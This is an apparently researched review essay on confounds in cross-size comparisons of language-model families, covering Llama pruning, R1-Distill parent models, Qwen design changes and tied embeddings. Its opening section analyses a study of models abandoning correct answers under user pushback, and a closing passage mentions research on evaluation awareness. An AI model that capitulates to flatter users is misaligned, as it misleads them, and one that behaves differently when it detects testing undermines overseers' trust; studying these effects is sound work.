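Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied what happens inside a model when it gives up a correct answer because a user objects. They asked eight instruction-tuned models trivia questions, then pushed back with simple doubt, an appeal to authority, an expression of distress, or an appeal to what other people think. They worded each kind of pushback five ways so that the results wouldn't depend on a single sentence.

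The researchers call it a flip when the model switches to a wrong answer and a hold when it keeps the right one. They took the set $Q$ of questions on which a model did both, recorded the residual stream just before its second answer, and averaged the difference:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\bar{\mathbf{a}}_q^{\,\text{flip}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_q^{\,\text{hold}}\right).$$

Comparing flips and holds on the same question keeps the direction $\mathbf{d}$ from merely separating hard questions from easy ones. The direction was then tested on questions left out of the average. The score is the chance that a flip lies further along $\mathbf{d}$ than a hold, so guessing gives 0.5.

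Before collecting any data, they set a validation gate that required the score to reach 0.70 and to beat a threshold calculated by shuffling the flip and hold labels within each question. To check the method, they used the same procedure to detect whether the user had pushed back at all, and it scored a perfect 1.0 in every model. The last column of the table compares the odds of flipping under emotional and simple pushback.

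| | Questions with both outcomes | Score | Shuffled-label threshold | Passes | Emotional ÷ simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | no | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | no | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | no | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | yes | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | yes | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | no | 0.86 |
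| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | no | 1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | yes | 2.37 |

Only the three models of 7B or larger pass. In Qwen the score stays low through 3B and then jumps, while in Llama it climbs steadily. The steady climb may not show how the direction emerges with scale, because Meta made the two small Llama models by pruning the 8B and then distilling them. Aamir and Bin Adil say the climb may reflect partial inheritance from the 8B, and they claim only that a usable direction appears somewhere between 3B and 7B or 8B.

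This is the right way to use the family. Llama 3.1 8B is still a useful check on Qwen because it comes from a different company and a separate training run. The two smaller Llamas add less, but they still add something because Meta post-trained them separately, which probably affects how readily a model backs down. The 3B model flipped on 44% of its correct answers, compared with 35% at 1B and 32% at 8B, so sharing a parent didn't make the three behave alike.

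The researchers are less strict about a second trend. At small sizes, the share of correct answers that pushback made wrong was several times the share of wrong answers it corrected, and this imbalance disappeared by 7B or 8B. They cite five Qwen points and three Llama points that all decline with size. The two families agree, but the three Llama points shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

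The main result has another possible confound. Each question was paired with each kind of pushback only once, so when a model flipped on a question in one trial and held in another, the two trials always used different kinds of pushback. If simple doubt makes a model flip much more often than distress does, a direction that only detects simple doubt will predict flips. Flip rates depend strongly on the kind of pushback in all three models that passed, but little or not at all in three of the five that failed. Shuffling the labels doesn't control for this confound.

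Aamir and Bin Adil recognized the problem and found signs of it in the first layer, where attention heads have barely begun to process the text. In Qwen 7B, 57% of those heads beat their own shuffled-label thresholds at separating flips from holds. They then calculated a direction within each kind of pushback, and these directions were broadly similar in every model. So the direction probably captures more than the kind of pushback, but part of the jump at 7B could still come from a change in which kind works best. Testing each question with several wordings of the same kind of pushback would settle this.

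They also tested whether models use the direction by removing it from the residual stream at every layer. In Qwen 7B, flips fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). Llama 8B showed no drop. Qwen 1.5B showed no clear drop, but its interval runs from a drop of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so an effect as large as the one at 7B remains possible. The researchers conclude that the margin by which a direction clears the gate predicts whether removing it has an effect. With three models and only one clear effect, this is at best a reasonable hypothesis. They did not test Qwen 14B this way because of their budget.

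The 0.70 threshold also makes the Llama result look firmer than it is. The 8B model passes by 0.010 and the 3B fails by 0.045, and the study gives no confidence intervals for these scores. I would put much more weight on Qwen's jump from 0.617 to 0.778.

### High agreement between parent and child

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, drew a stronger conclusion from two of the same Llama models. Jeong tested whether different models arrange emotions in the same way, such as placing "anxious" close to "nervous" and far from "blissful". Jeong ran short passages about 21 emotions through each model, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. Comparing the resulting 21 vectors gives a similarity for each of 210 pairs of emotions. Two models agree if the pairs have a similar order of similarity in both.

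| | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ten pairs of instruction-tuned models from five families, average | 0.834 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.919 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.910 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base and instruction-tuned | 0.918 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 0.950 |

The 3B and 8B Llamas agreed more than any other pair of instruction-tuned models. Jeong takes this as evidence that family identity persists across a 2.7-fold difference in size, and describes the two as sharing an architectural lineage but trained at different times on different data mixtures. Jeong doesn't mention that Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B, then trained it further by distillation from the 8B.

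The 3B model started with weights from the 8B, which offers a simpler explanation for their similarity. The instruction-tuned 3B agrees with the 8B about as closely as it agrees with its own base model (0.919 and 0.918). An instruction-tuned model is expected to resemble its base model because it started with the base model's weights.

Inheritance could also explain why emotions separate best at a similar depth in both models, at layer 11 of 28 in the 3B and layer 12 of 32 in the 8B. If Meta removed four layers and kept the rest in order, layer 11 of the 3B came from somewhere between layers 11 and 15 of the 8B, so pruning alone would tend to produce a close match. Jeong instead regards this position as a family signature.

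This doesn't prove that inherited weights caused the extra agreement. The other nine pairs average about 0.825, so most of the similarity doesn't depend on a common ancestor, leaving only about 0.09 to explain. The two Llamas also share a tokenizer and probably much of their training text, and the small one learned from the large one's outputs. Vicidomini found a similar family effect in how models arrange kinds of truth, and couldn't separate these causes either.

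Jeong's Llama result can't distinguish the effect of family identity from that of inheritance or distillation, because Jeong doesn't measure any family at two sizes that were trained separately. Jeong includes Qwen2.5 only at 1.5B, but the same procedure would work on the 7B model. If the two Qwen2.5 models also score about 0.92, family identity can explain the Llama result without inherited weights. If they score about 0.83, like unrelated models, inheritance or distillation becomes the better explanation.

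The study's correlations with size also rest on fewer independent models than the 12 it tested. Wider models had activations that pointed in more varied directions (p = 0.0001), but the 12 models are six pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions, and one of the six base models descends from another. That leaves five separate starting points. A rank test on five independent points in perfect order would give a p-value of only about 0.017. The trend may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

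### DeepSeek-R1-Distill: one name, several parents

DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning other companies' open models on reasoning generated by its large model, R1. It calls this distillation, but the smaller models were trained on R1's text, not to match its output probabilities. An appendix to *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) lists the parent model for each of five sizes.

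| R1-Distill model | Parent |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B |

DeepSeek also released a 70B version built on Llama 3.3. Researchers are unlikely to miss the switch between Qwen and Llama, because it shows in the models' names, but a change within the Qwen models is easier to overlook. The two smaller ones descend from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had trained further on mathematical text, and the two larger ones from the general-purpose Qwen2.5. A study of mathematical reasoning that compares all four therefore switches from math-specialized to general-purpose parents between 7B and 14B.

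Minegishi and colleagues used these four sizes to study whether reasoning models revisit earlier states of thought, as when a model writes "Wait" and checks its work. They split each written solution at the line breaks, averaged the activations within each step, and clustered the steps into 200 groups, such as additions or multiplications. They then connected the groups in the order the model visited them to make a "reasoning graph" for each problem.

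A solution contains a cycle if it leaves a group and later returns to it. The graph's diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between any two groups that the path connects, with each step's length equal to the distance between the groups' average activations. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the number of cycles, the diameter and accuracy all rose with model size. The share of solutions with at least one cycle rose to 100% at 14B and then fell slightly at 32B, which the researchers attribute to the 14B model's habit of switching languages partway through a solution.

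Minegishi and colleagues attribute the trends to model capacity and do not discuss the change of parent model. That change could have contributed to the rise from 7B to 14B because, for example, a model with extra mathematical training might go more directly to an answer and return to earlier steps less often. But the number of cycles also rose from 1.5B to 7B and from 14B to 32B, where the type of parent stays the same, so the change can't explain the whole trend. It mainly makes the size of the rise from 7B to 14B, and therefore the shape of the curve, unreliable.

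Another problem is that the diameter is measured in each model's own activation space, and the paper describes no adjustment for differences in scale between models. Larger models usually have wider residual streams, and distances tend to grow with more dimensions or larger activations. A bigger diameter at 32B might therefore mean that the model explored more ideas, or just that its activations were further apart. The diameter also grew from early to late layers within a single model. The researchers interpret this as broader exploration, but it could equally be because the residual stream accumulates additions from layer to layer. Cycle counts don't depend on the scale of the activations, though a longer solution has more chances to return to a group.

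The study's comparisons at a single size are much sounder, because the models compared have the same ancestry and the same width. R1-Distill 32B produced about five cycles per solution, many more than its parent, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two versions of a set of 1,000 reasoning examples, and the better version led to larger diameters.

The same approach would improve the comparison across sizes. Each distilled model has a known parent, so a researcher could measure both and compare the increase in cycles at each size. That would remove differences already present in the parents, but not differences in how the parents respond to the fine-tuning. To measure those, the researcher could fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same R1 text and compare the results. If they differ as much as the 7B and 14B distilled models do, scale isn't needed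 to explain the gap between those two sizes.

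## Qwen: sizes that differ in data, context length, depth and post-training

Alibaba's own Qwen models are better for comparing sizes than the R1-Distill models that DeepSeek built on some of them. Qwen2.5 has seven ordinary text models and Qwen3 has six. All of them use GQA, and Alibaba doesn't report pruning any of them from a larger model or distilling them during pretraining. But other properties change partway through the size range, and not all at the same size, so the fairness of a comparison depends on which sizes it includes.

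Qwen3, from 2025, is apparently the newest generation with a technical report that covers its text models size by size. For Qwen3.5, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the multimodal Omni line, while *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a company blog post as the official source for the main family. Despite this, researchers already compare Qwen3.5 models across sizes. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses five, from 0.8B to 27B. For the newer Qwen4, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the release of one model's weights on December 4. The weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max are closed, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), so outsiders can't examine the internals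 of the largest Qwen4 model.

### The sizes side by side

The Qwen2 figures come from *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), and most of the Qwen3 figures come from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A 32K context is 32,768 tokens.

| | Token budget | Listed context | Layers | Query / key-value heads | Embeddings | Base model released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 12 trillion | up to 128K | 24 | 14 / 2 | tied | yes |
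| Qwen2-1.5B | 7 trillion | up to 128K | 28 | 12 / 2 | tied | yes |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 trillion | up to 128K | 28 | 28 / 4 | separate | yes |
| Qwen2-72B | 7 trillion | up to 128K | 80 | 64 / 8 | separate | yes |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | up to 18 trillion | 32K | 24 | 14 / 2 | tied | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | up to 18 trillion | 32K | 28 | 12 / 2 | tied | yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | up to 18 trillion | 32K | 36 | 16 / 2 | tied | yes |
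| Qwen2.5-7B | up to 18 trillion | 128K | 28 | 28 / 4 | separate | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | up to 18 trillion | 128K | 48 | 40 / 8 | separate | yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | up to 18 trillion | 128K | 64 | 40 / 8 | separate | yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | up to 18 trillion | 128K | 80 | 64 / 8 | separate | yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 32K | 28 | 16 / 8 | tied | yes |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36 trillion | 32K | 28 | 16 / 8 | tied | yes |
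| Qwen3-4B | 36 trillion | 128K | 36 | 32 / 8 | tied | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 128K | 36 | 32 / 8 | separate | yes |
| Qwen3-14B | 36 trillion | 128K | 40 | 40 / 8 | separate | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 trillion | 128K | 64 | 64 / 8 | separate | no |

The table leaves out the mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. Either number could count as its size, which makes such models awkward to compare with the others. Qwen built the experts in Qwen2's MoE model, 57B-A14B, from copies of the 7B model's feed-forward layers, reset half of each expert's parameters to random values, and trained the result on another 4.5 trillion tokens.

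### What Qwen discloses about the data

Qwen2 has the clearest difference in training text between sizes. Qwen first collected 7 trillion tokens, then relaxed its quality filter and got 12 trillion. A model trained on the larger set did not perform significantly better, so Qwen used the smaller, cleaner set for the larger models, partly to save money, and trained only the 0.5B model on all 12 trillion tokens.

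The smallest Qwen2 model was therefore trained on more text than the others, and on average worse text. That could affect which facts appeared in its training data, or how much repetition did, which matters for copying. If 0.5B departs from the trend in the other sizes, its data is as good an explanation as its size. Excluding it solves the problem but leaves only three dense models, with a tenfold gap in size between the largest two.

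Qwen has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train each size of Qwen2.5. NVIDIA's page for the 7B model describes the dataset as "a maximum of 18 trillion tokens", and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), which compares six of the sizes, gives 18 trillion for the whole family. Every size may have been trained on all 18 trillion, but a researcher shouldn't assume so, because Qwen trained its smallest model on a different number of tokens one generation earlier.

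Qwen3's report is more explicit about training data. Qwen trained every size on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, then hundreds of billions from long documents. The report doesn't give each source's share of the data, or the learning rates and batch sizes, which Qwen set separately for each model. Qwen also used its earlier Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of the training text, including textbooks and code. Finding the same mechanism in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that it is universal than finding it in Qwen3 and another company's models.

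Training every size on the same number of tokens also doesn't bring them to the same stage of training. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter and Qwen3-32B on about 1,100. No family can hold both total tokens and tokens per parameter constant as size grows, so researchers have to choose which to match across sizes, and Qwen3 lets them match total tokens.

### Layer counts that go up and down

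Depth usually grows with size, but Qwen2.5 has 28 layers at 1.5B, 36 at 3B and 28 again at 7B. The 7B model gets its extra parameters from width, with a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions compared with 2,048 at 3B.

Depth matters because researchers often report where something happens in a model as a fraction of its layers. Suppose a model always finishes identifying the subject of a sentence at layer 14, whatever its size. The reported position would be 50% at 1.5B, 39% at 3B, 50% at 7B and 29% at 14B. A study of only the 7B and 14B models would conclude that larger models identify the subject earlier, even though the layer was the same. If the process instead always took half the network, the layer number would go from 14 to 18, back to 14 and then to 24, and a study that reported only layer numbers could mistake this for a real shift. Reporting both the layer and the fraction lets readers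 catch either mistake.

The uneven depth can even help researchers separate the effects of depth and size, which they can't do in a family where the two always rise together. Between 3B and 7B, size more than doubles while depth falls, so a location that depends on depth should move differently from one that depends on size.

The same step also replaces tied embeddings with separate ones and raises the number of key-value heads per layer from two to four. This is the sharpest change between neighboring Qwen2.5 sizes, and Aamir and Bin Adil found the jump in their capitulation score at exactly this step. Their Qwen result avoids the inheritance problem of the small Llama models, but the jump may still be partly due to the change in design.

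Qwen3 has two unusually well-matched pairs. The 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same number of layers and heads, both tie their embeddings, and differ mainly in width. The 4B and 8B models also match in layers and heads, so their head counts are directly comparable, although only the 4B ties its embeddings. Across the full range of sizes, the number of query heads that share a key-value head rises from two to eight, so any study that zeroes values has the same counting problem as in Llama 2.

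### Context length: a difference that may not be in the weights

The listed context rises from 32K to 128K between 3B and 7B in Qwen2.5, and between 1.7B and 4B in Qwen3. The Qwen3 report indicates that all sizes trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens for most of pretraining and 32,768 in the last stage, so the larger models' longer context does not come from training on longer documents. YaRN and dual chunk attention, both applied at inference, extend the usable length from 32K to 128K. Yang and colleagues describe the same approach for Qwen2 and give one maximum context length for the whole series.

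Real differences in training length would matter because of how these models encode position. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, pair $k$ contributes to the attention score in proportion to

$$\cos\big((m-n)\,\theta_k + \varphi_k\big), \qquad \theta_k = b^{-2k/d_h},$$

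where $d_h$ is the head size, $b$ is a constant called the base and $\varphi_k$ depends on the contents of the query and key. Each pair acts like a clock hand. Fast hands distinguish neighboring tokens, and slow ones distinguish tokens thousands of positions apart.

When Qwen moved to longer text, it raised the base of its rotary position embeddings from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which slows the rotation of nearly all the dimension pairs. With 128 dimensions per head, a pair in the middle of the range now completes a turn about every 6,300 tokens instead of every 628, and the slowest pair takes 5 million tokens instead of about 54,000. Attention heads that rely on distance have to adapt, while heads that match content over a long range gain slow-moving pairs whose contribution barely changes with distance. If a family made this change only in its large models, they might seem to develop long-range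 heads because of their size.

Within Qwen3, listed context length is a minor confound for studies that use prompts under 32K tokens, if the researcher leaves the context extension off at every size. Dual chunk attention doesn't change the result when a text fits into one chunk, but YaRN still rescales attention weights, so switching it on only for the larger models would create a confound. The smallest Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models differ in a less obvious way: their attention heads have 64 dimensions instead of 128, and so half as many rotary frequencies.

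A researcher can also study long-context training without changing size. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes 7B and 14B models that Qwen developed from Qwen2.5, with the same architecture, to handle a million tokens. If an attention head differs between the ordinary 7B and its 1M version, parameter count can't be the reason. The cause could be the longer text or the additional training that the 1M models had. Research suites can vary training length more cleanly.

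### What tied embeddings do to readings from early layers

Tying the input and output embeddings saves the largest share of parameters in small models, so Qwen ties them in its small models and separates them in the large ones. The switch falls between 1.5B and 7B in Qwen2, between 3B and 7B in Qwen2.5, and between 4B and 8B in Qwen3. This slightly distorts size comparisons based on total parameters. Qwen3-4B has one vocabulary matrix, which makes up about 10% of its parameters, while Qwen3-8B has two, which make up 15%. The 8B model therefore has 2.04 times as many parameters in total but 1.91 times as many outside these matrices.

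The methods most at risk are those that read a model's developing prediction from its middle layers. The logit lens takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ at some layer and applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ as if that layer were the last:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

Before the first layer, the residual stream is just the embedding $e_i$ of the current token. A tied model uses the same embeddings as its output matrix, so the logit lens gives token $j$ a score of essentially $e_i \cdot e_j$. An embedding usually has a high dot product with itself, so the lens tends to return the current token. In a model with separate matrices, the score is $e_i \cdot u_j$, where $u_j$ is token $j$'s output vector, and training can make this score favor words that often come next. Lens readings from tied and untied models therefore mean different things even if the models'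 layers work identically.

The tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a correction for each layer before applying the output matrix. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) used it in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* to compare tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. At the input, the lens's prediction differed from the model's final prediction by about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. The difference between the two models persisted through the early layers and then narrowed.

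They trace it to how the shared matrix is trained. Both its input and output roles contribute to the training signal, but about 70% of the signal in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side, so the finished matrix looks more like an output matrix. After the best linear alignment, its token vectors had an average similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.53 with its input vectors. A comparison of GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied) gave 0.64 and 0.51. The first layers of a tied model therefore start from vectors that training has shaped mainly for output.

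To test the cause, Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied model with the input-side signal multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, its matrix had moved slightly in the predicted direction. Similarity to the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. With one run per setting, this is suggestive at best. The similarity results from the two pairs of models are stronger evidence because the pairs agree. It is less certain that tying caused the 2.2-bit gap, because the two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset.

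Lopardo and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B and found the same pattern, with the tied 4B harder to read in its early layers. That comparison can't isolate the effect of tying, because the 8B is twice as large. They acknowledge this, and note that Qwen's training data is closed and may differ between sizes. If a lens study finds that larger Qwen models begin forming their answers in earlier layers, the switch to separate embeddings could account for part of the trend.

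Tying doesn't always make a model worse. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, trained small models in the style of Qwen3 on equal numbers of tokens. At 142M parameters, a separate output matrix added 27% to the parameter count, but the loss was still slightly higher than the tied version's. They ran one seed, so the losses may really be about equal. Either way, the effect of tying probably depends on model size, so an effect measured at 1B can't be used as a fixed correction for the smallest models in a family.

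The safest comparisons are between models that all have tied embeddings or all have untied ones. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* includes three tied Qwen2.5 models (0.5B, 1.5B and 3B) and three untied ones (7B, 14B and 32B), so it could check any trend within each group. If a trend appears within both groups, the difference in tying didn't create it.

### Qwen3's post-training changes between 14B and 32B

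Qwen's most important difference for studies of chat models comes after pretraining. Qwen3's models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, which Qwen calls non-thinking and thinking modes. Its two flagship models, 32B and 235B-A22B, learned this in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, which gives the model basic patterns of reasoning.
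2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 hard problems with answers that a program can check.
3. Further fine-tuning on a mixture of answers with and without written reasoning, so that one model handles both.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and matching human preferences.

The other six models (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B) skipped this pipeline. Qwen used what it calls strong-to-weak distillation instead. Each student first trained on answers that larger models had written in both modes. It then wrote its own answers, and Qwen adjusted it to bring its probabilities closer to a teacher's at every token. If the student's answer to prompt $x$ is $y$, this second phase reduces

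$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; P_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In Gemma 2's pretraining, the teacher scored existing text. Here it scores text the student has just produced, so the student gets guidance on the mistakes it actually makes.

The teacher was either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the report doesn't specify which one taught each student. Of the six dense chat models, the five smaller ones were therefore distilled, while the 32B model went through reinforcement learning and may have taught some of the others. This affects trends across size in any property that post-training shapes, such as when a model refuses, how it describes itself, or how much its answer depends on its written reasoning. A mechanism that first appears at 32B might come from reinforcement learning rather than size,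 and 14B and 32B might agree closely because one taught the other.

In Qwen's preliminary experiments, distillation gave better results than the four-stage pipeline with about a tenth of the computing time. It raised both the share of problems a small model solved on its first attempt and the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts. The second gain resembles what Goyal and colleagues found in their 1B students, where distillation from a teacher led the students to spread probability over more of the plausible answers. Measurements based on how varied a model's answers are could therefore shift at 32B because of the training method.

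Benchmark scores show no obvious break between the 14B and 32B models. With reasoning switched on, the 14B scored 79.3 on problems from the 2024 AIME and the 32B scored 81.4. At least part of this similarity was there before post-training, since the base models scored 62.0 and 61.6 on MATH, another set of competition problems. Distillation may also have narrowed the gap, because it pulls students toward a teacher's level.

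Researchers can avoid this problem by studying base models, which are available for five of the six dense sizes. At launch, Qwen did not release base weights for 32B or 235B-A22B, though its report gives their scores. Those two models went through the full post-training pipeline, so outsiders can't measure how much it changed them. For the dense models up to 14B, they can compare each model before and after post-training. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) takes this approach, listing base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 at 4B and 8B and of several Qwen3.5 models. Differences in pipeline also can't explain Xin's finding that post-training helped greatly at 1.7B and hardly at all at 4B, because Qwen distilled both models.

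These differences qualify Qwen's reputation as a good family for studying scale. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Ormerod, 2026) calls the dense Qwen3 models "particularly well-suited" to studying how performance changes with parameter count, because their sizes increase smoothly, while Llama has a large gap between 8B and 70B. The paper is about educational testing, not interpretability. It fine-tunes Qwen3 models to answer exam questions as students of a given ability would, in order to estimate how hard each question is without a field trial.

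For that purpose the recommendation is reasonable. The sizes are closely spaced, the token budgets are equal, and every model gets the same fine-tuning, which probably weakens whatever post-training left behind. A 32B run would still have to start from a post-trained model, because no base version is available. The recommendation doesn't transfer to research on mechanisms, where a smooth run of parameter counts is little help if the embeddings and post-training change along the way. (Ormerod also lists the 4B model's context as 32K and describes the family's attention as having bias terms. The Qwen3 report gives 128K and says that Qwen removed the biases.)

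### Two studies that stay on one side of the Qwen2.5 break

*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses the three smallest Qwen2.5 models to test whether induction heads can do more than copy. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a simple induction head at the next "San" would attend to both "Antonio" and "Francisco", so choosing between them requires context.

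The researchers built sequences from random tokens in which the same problem arises constantly. They arranged a few tokens in several fixed orders, such as *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a*, and joined these chunks at random. After *c*, the next token depends on which chunk the model is in. In a harder version, the chunks followed one of several fixed orders.

All three models learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Some induction heads, mostly in later layers, learned to attend to the right earlier example, while those in earlier layers attended to all the earlier examples. Linear probes showed that other heads carried information about whether the current chunk matched the previous one. When one such head in layer 13 of the 1.5B model was switched off, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it mostly no longer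 distinguished which chunk they belonged to. This is good evidence for a two-step mechanism and doesn't depend on comparing sizes. Some of the experiments also gave similar results in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B.

The three models allow a fairly clean comparison across sizes. All three tie their embeddings and list the same context length, though context length hardly matters here because the main test sequences were at most 512 tokens long. Depth rises steadily from 24 to 36 layers. But differences in attention-head design complicate two of the study's observations about scale.

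First, switching off every induction head reduced the 0.5B and 1.5B models to chance, while the 3B model stayed above it. Head count explains this at least as well as the idea that larger models have more backup. The 0.5B and 1.5B models both have 336 query heads, while the 3B has 576, some of which may do a little induction without scoring high enough to count as induction heads. Tripling the parameters from 0.5B to 1.5B without adding heads didn't keep the model above chance.

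Second, probes identified the larger chunks more accurately in larger models. The head size doubles from 64 to 128 between 0.5B and 1.5B, which gives each probe twice as many inputs. It stays the same between 1.5B and 3B, so an improvement between those sizes is better evidence of an effect of scale. But each layer's reported score is that of its best head, and the 3B model has 16 heads per layer to choose from, compared with 12 in the 1.5B model.

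Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, used the instruction-tuned 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B models, all above the break. They wanted models to describe their own activations in words. They recorded each model's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by one of nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics, and subtracted the average over all topics. In a new prompt asking for the meaning of a placeholder word, they then replaced that word's embedding with the result.

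On its own this almost never works. The researchers therefore trained an adapter, a small function that translates the activation $h$ into something the model can read, while leaving the model itself unchanged:

$$f(h) = Wh + b.$$

A description counted as correct if a separate text-matching model placed the right topic among its 100 closest matches. Fewer than 2% of descriptions were correct at any size without a trained adapter, but with one, the score rose steadily from 7B to 72B.

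Larger models are better at most things, including describing topics, so the study includes a baseline, named after the game Taboo, in which each model describes the topic without naming it. The same matching procedure scores these descriptions. Taboo scores stopped improving at an intermediate size, while the adapter scores kept rising toward the Taboo scores. Pepper and colleagues conclude that self-interpretation improves faster than general ability.

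This study's choice of sizes avoids the tying problem, which would otherwise be serious because the adapter writes directly into the embedding layer. In the 3B model, that layer would have been shaped mostly by predicting output. The four models also share a listed context length, but how much text each was trained on is undisclosed.

The Taboo baseline controls well for what a model knows and can express, but it uses no adapter, so it doesn't control for the adapter growing with the model. Because $W$ has one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream, it has 12.8 million parameters at 7B and 67 million at 72B. The researchers also pooled activations from the middle half of the layers, which is 14 layers at 7B and 40 at 72B. If every layer contributed equally, the 72B model's adapter had almost three times as many training examples as the 7B model's. Part of the improvement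 could therefore come from a larger adapter trained on more examples. However, more than 90% of the variation in the topic activations lies in about 200 dimensions, so much of the extra capacity may go unused.

Qwen2.5 14B and 32B allow a partial check because their residual streams have the same width, 5,120, so their adapters have the same number of parameters. A rise in the adapter score between those two sizes can't come from a larger adapter, though it could still come from the additional pooled layers. A fuller check would draw the same number of examples from each model and repeat the comparison with a much smaller adapter from the same study. That adapter multiplies the activation by one number and adds a learned vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked the right topic first 79% of the time, against 94% for the full adapter, so it is accurate enough to show whether the trend remains.

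## Gemma 3 and Gemma 4: sizes built from different parts, and the studies of evaluation awareness

In Gemma 3, Google removed the largest difference in how the Gemma 2 sizes were trained. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), every size, including the 27B, was trained by distillation from a teacher model. Other differences between sizes remain, mostly between 1B and 4B. Gemma 4 is even harder to compare across sizes, because its small models contain parts that its large ones lack, and the ranking of its models by size depends on how parameters are counted.

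Gemma models also feature in a dispute over whether evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, grows with model size. One study that relied heavily on Gemma 3 concluded that it does, while another found that it shrinks with size in Gemma 2.

### Gemma 3: text-only models at the bottom

| | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 6 trillion | 2 trillion | 4 trillion | 12 trillion | 14 trillion |
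| Input | text | text | text, images | text, images | text, images |
| Context | 32K | 32K | 128K | 128K | 128K |
| Embedding parameters | 170M | 302M | 675M | 1,012M | 1,416M |
| Other language parameters | 100M | 698M | 3,209M | 10,759M | 25,600M |
| Tokens per parameter outside the embeddings | 60,000 | 2,900 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 550 |

The technical report doesn't cover the 270M model. Its token budget and context length come from the model card, Google's *Gemma 3 270M*, and its parameter counts come from Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*. The number of training tokens rises with size from 1B upward, but the 270M model was trained on more tokens than either the 1B or the 4B. Embeddings make up 63% of the 270M model's parameters and 5% of the 27B model's. Between these two models, total parameters grow a hundredfold, while parameters outside the embeddings grow 256-fold.

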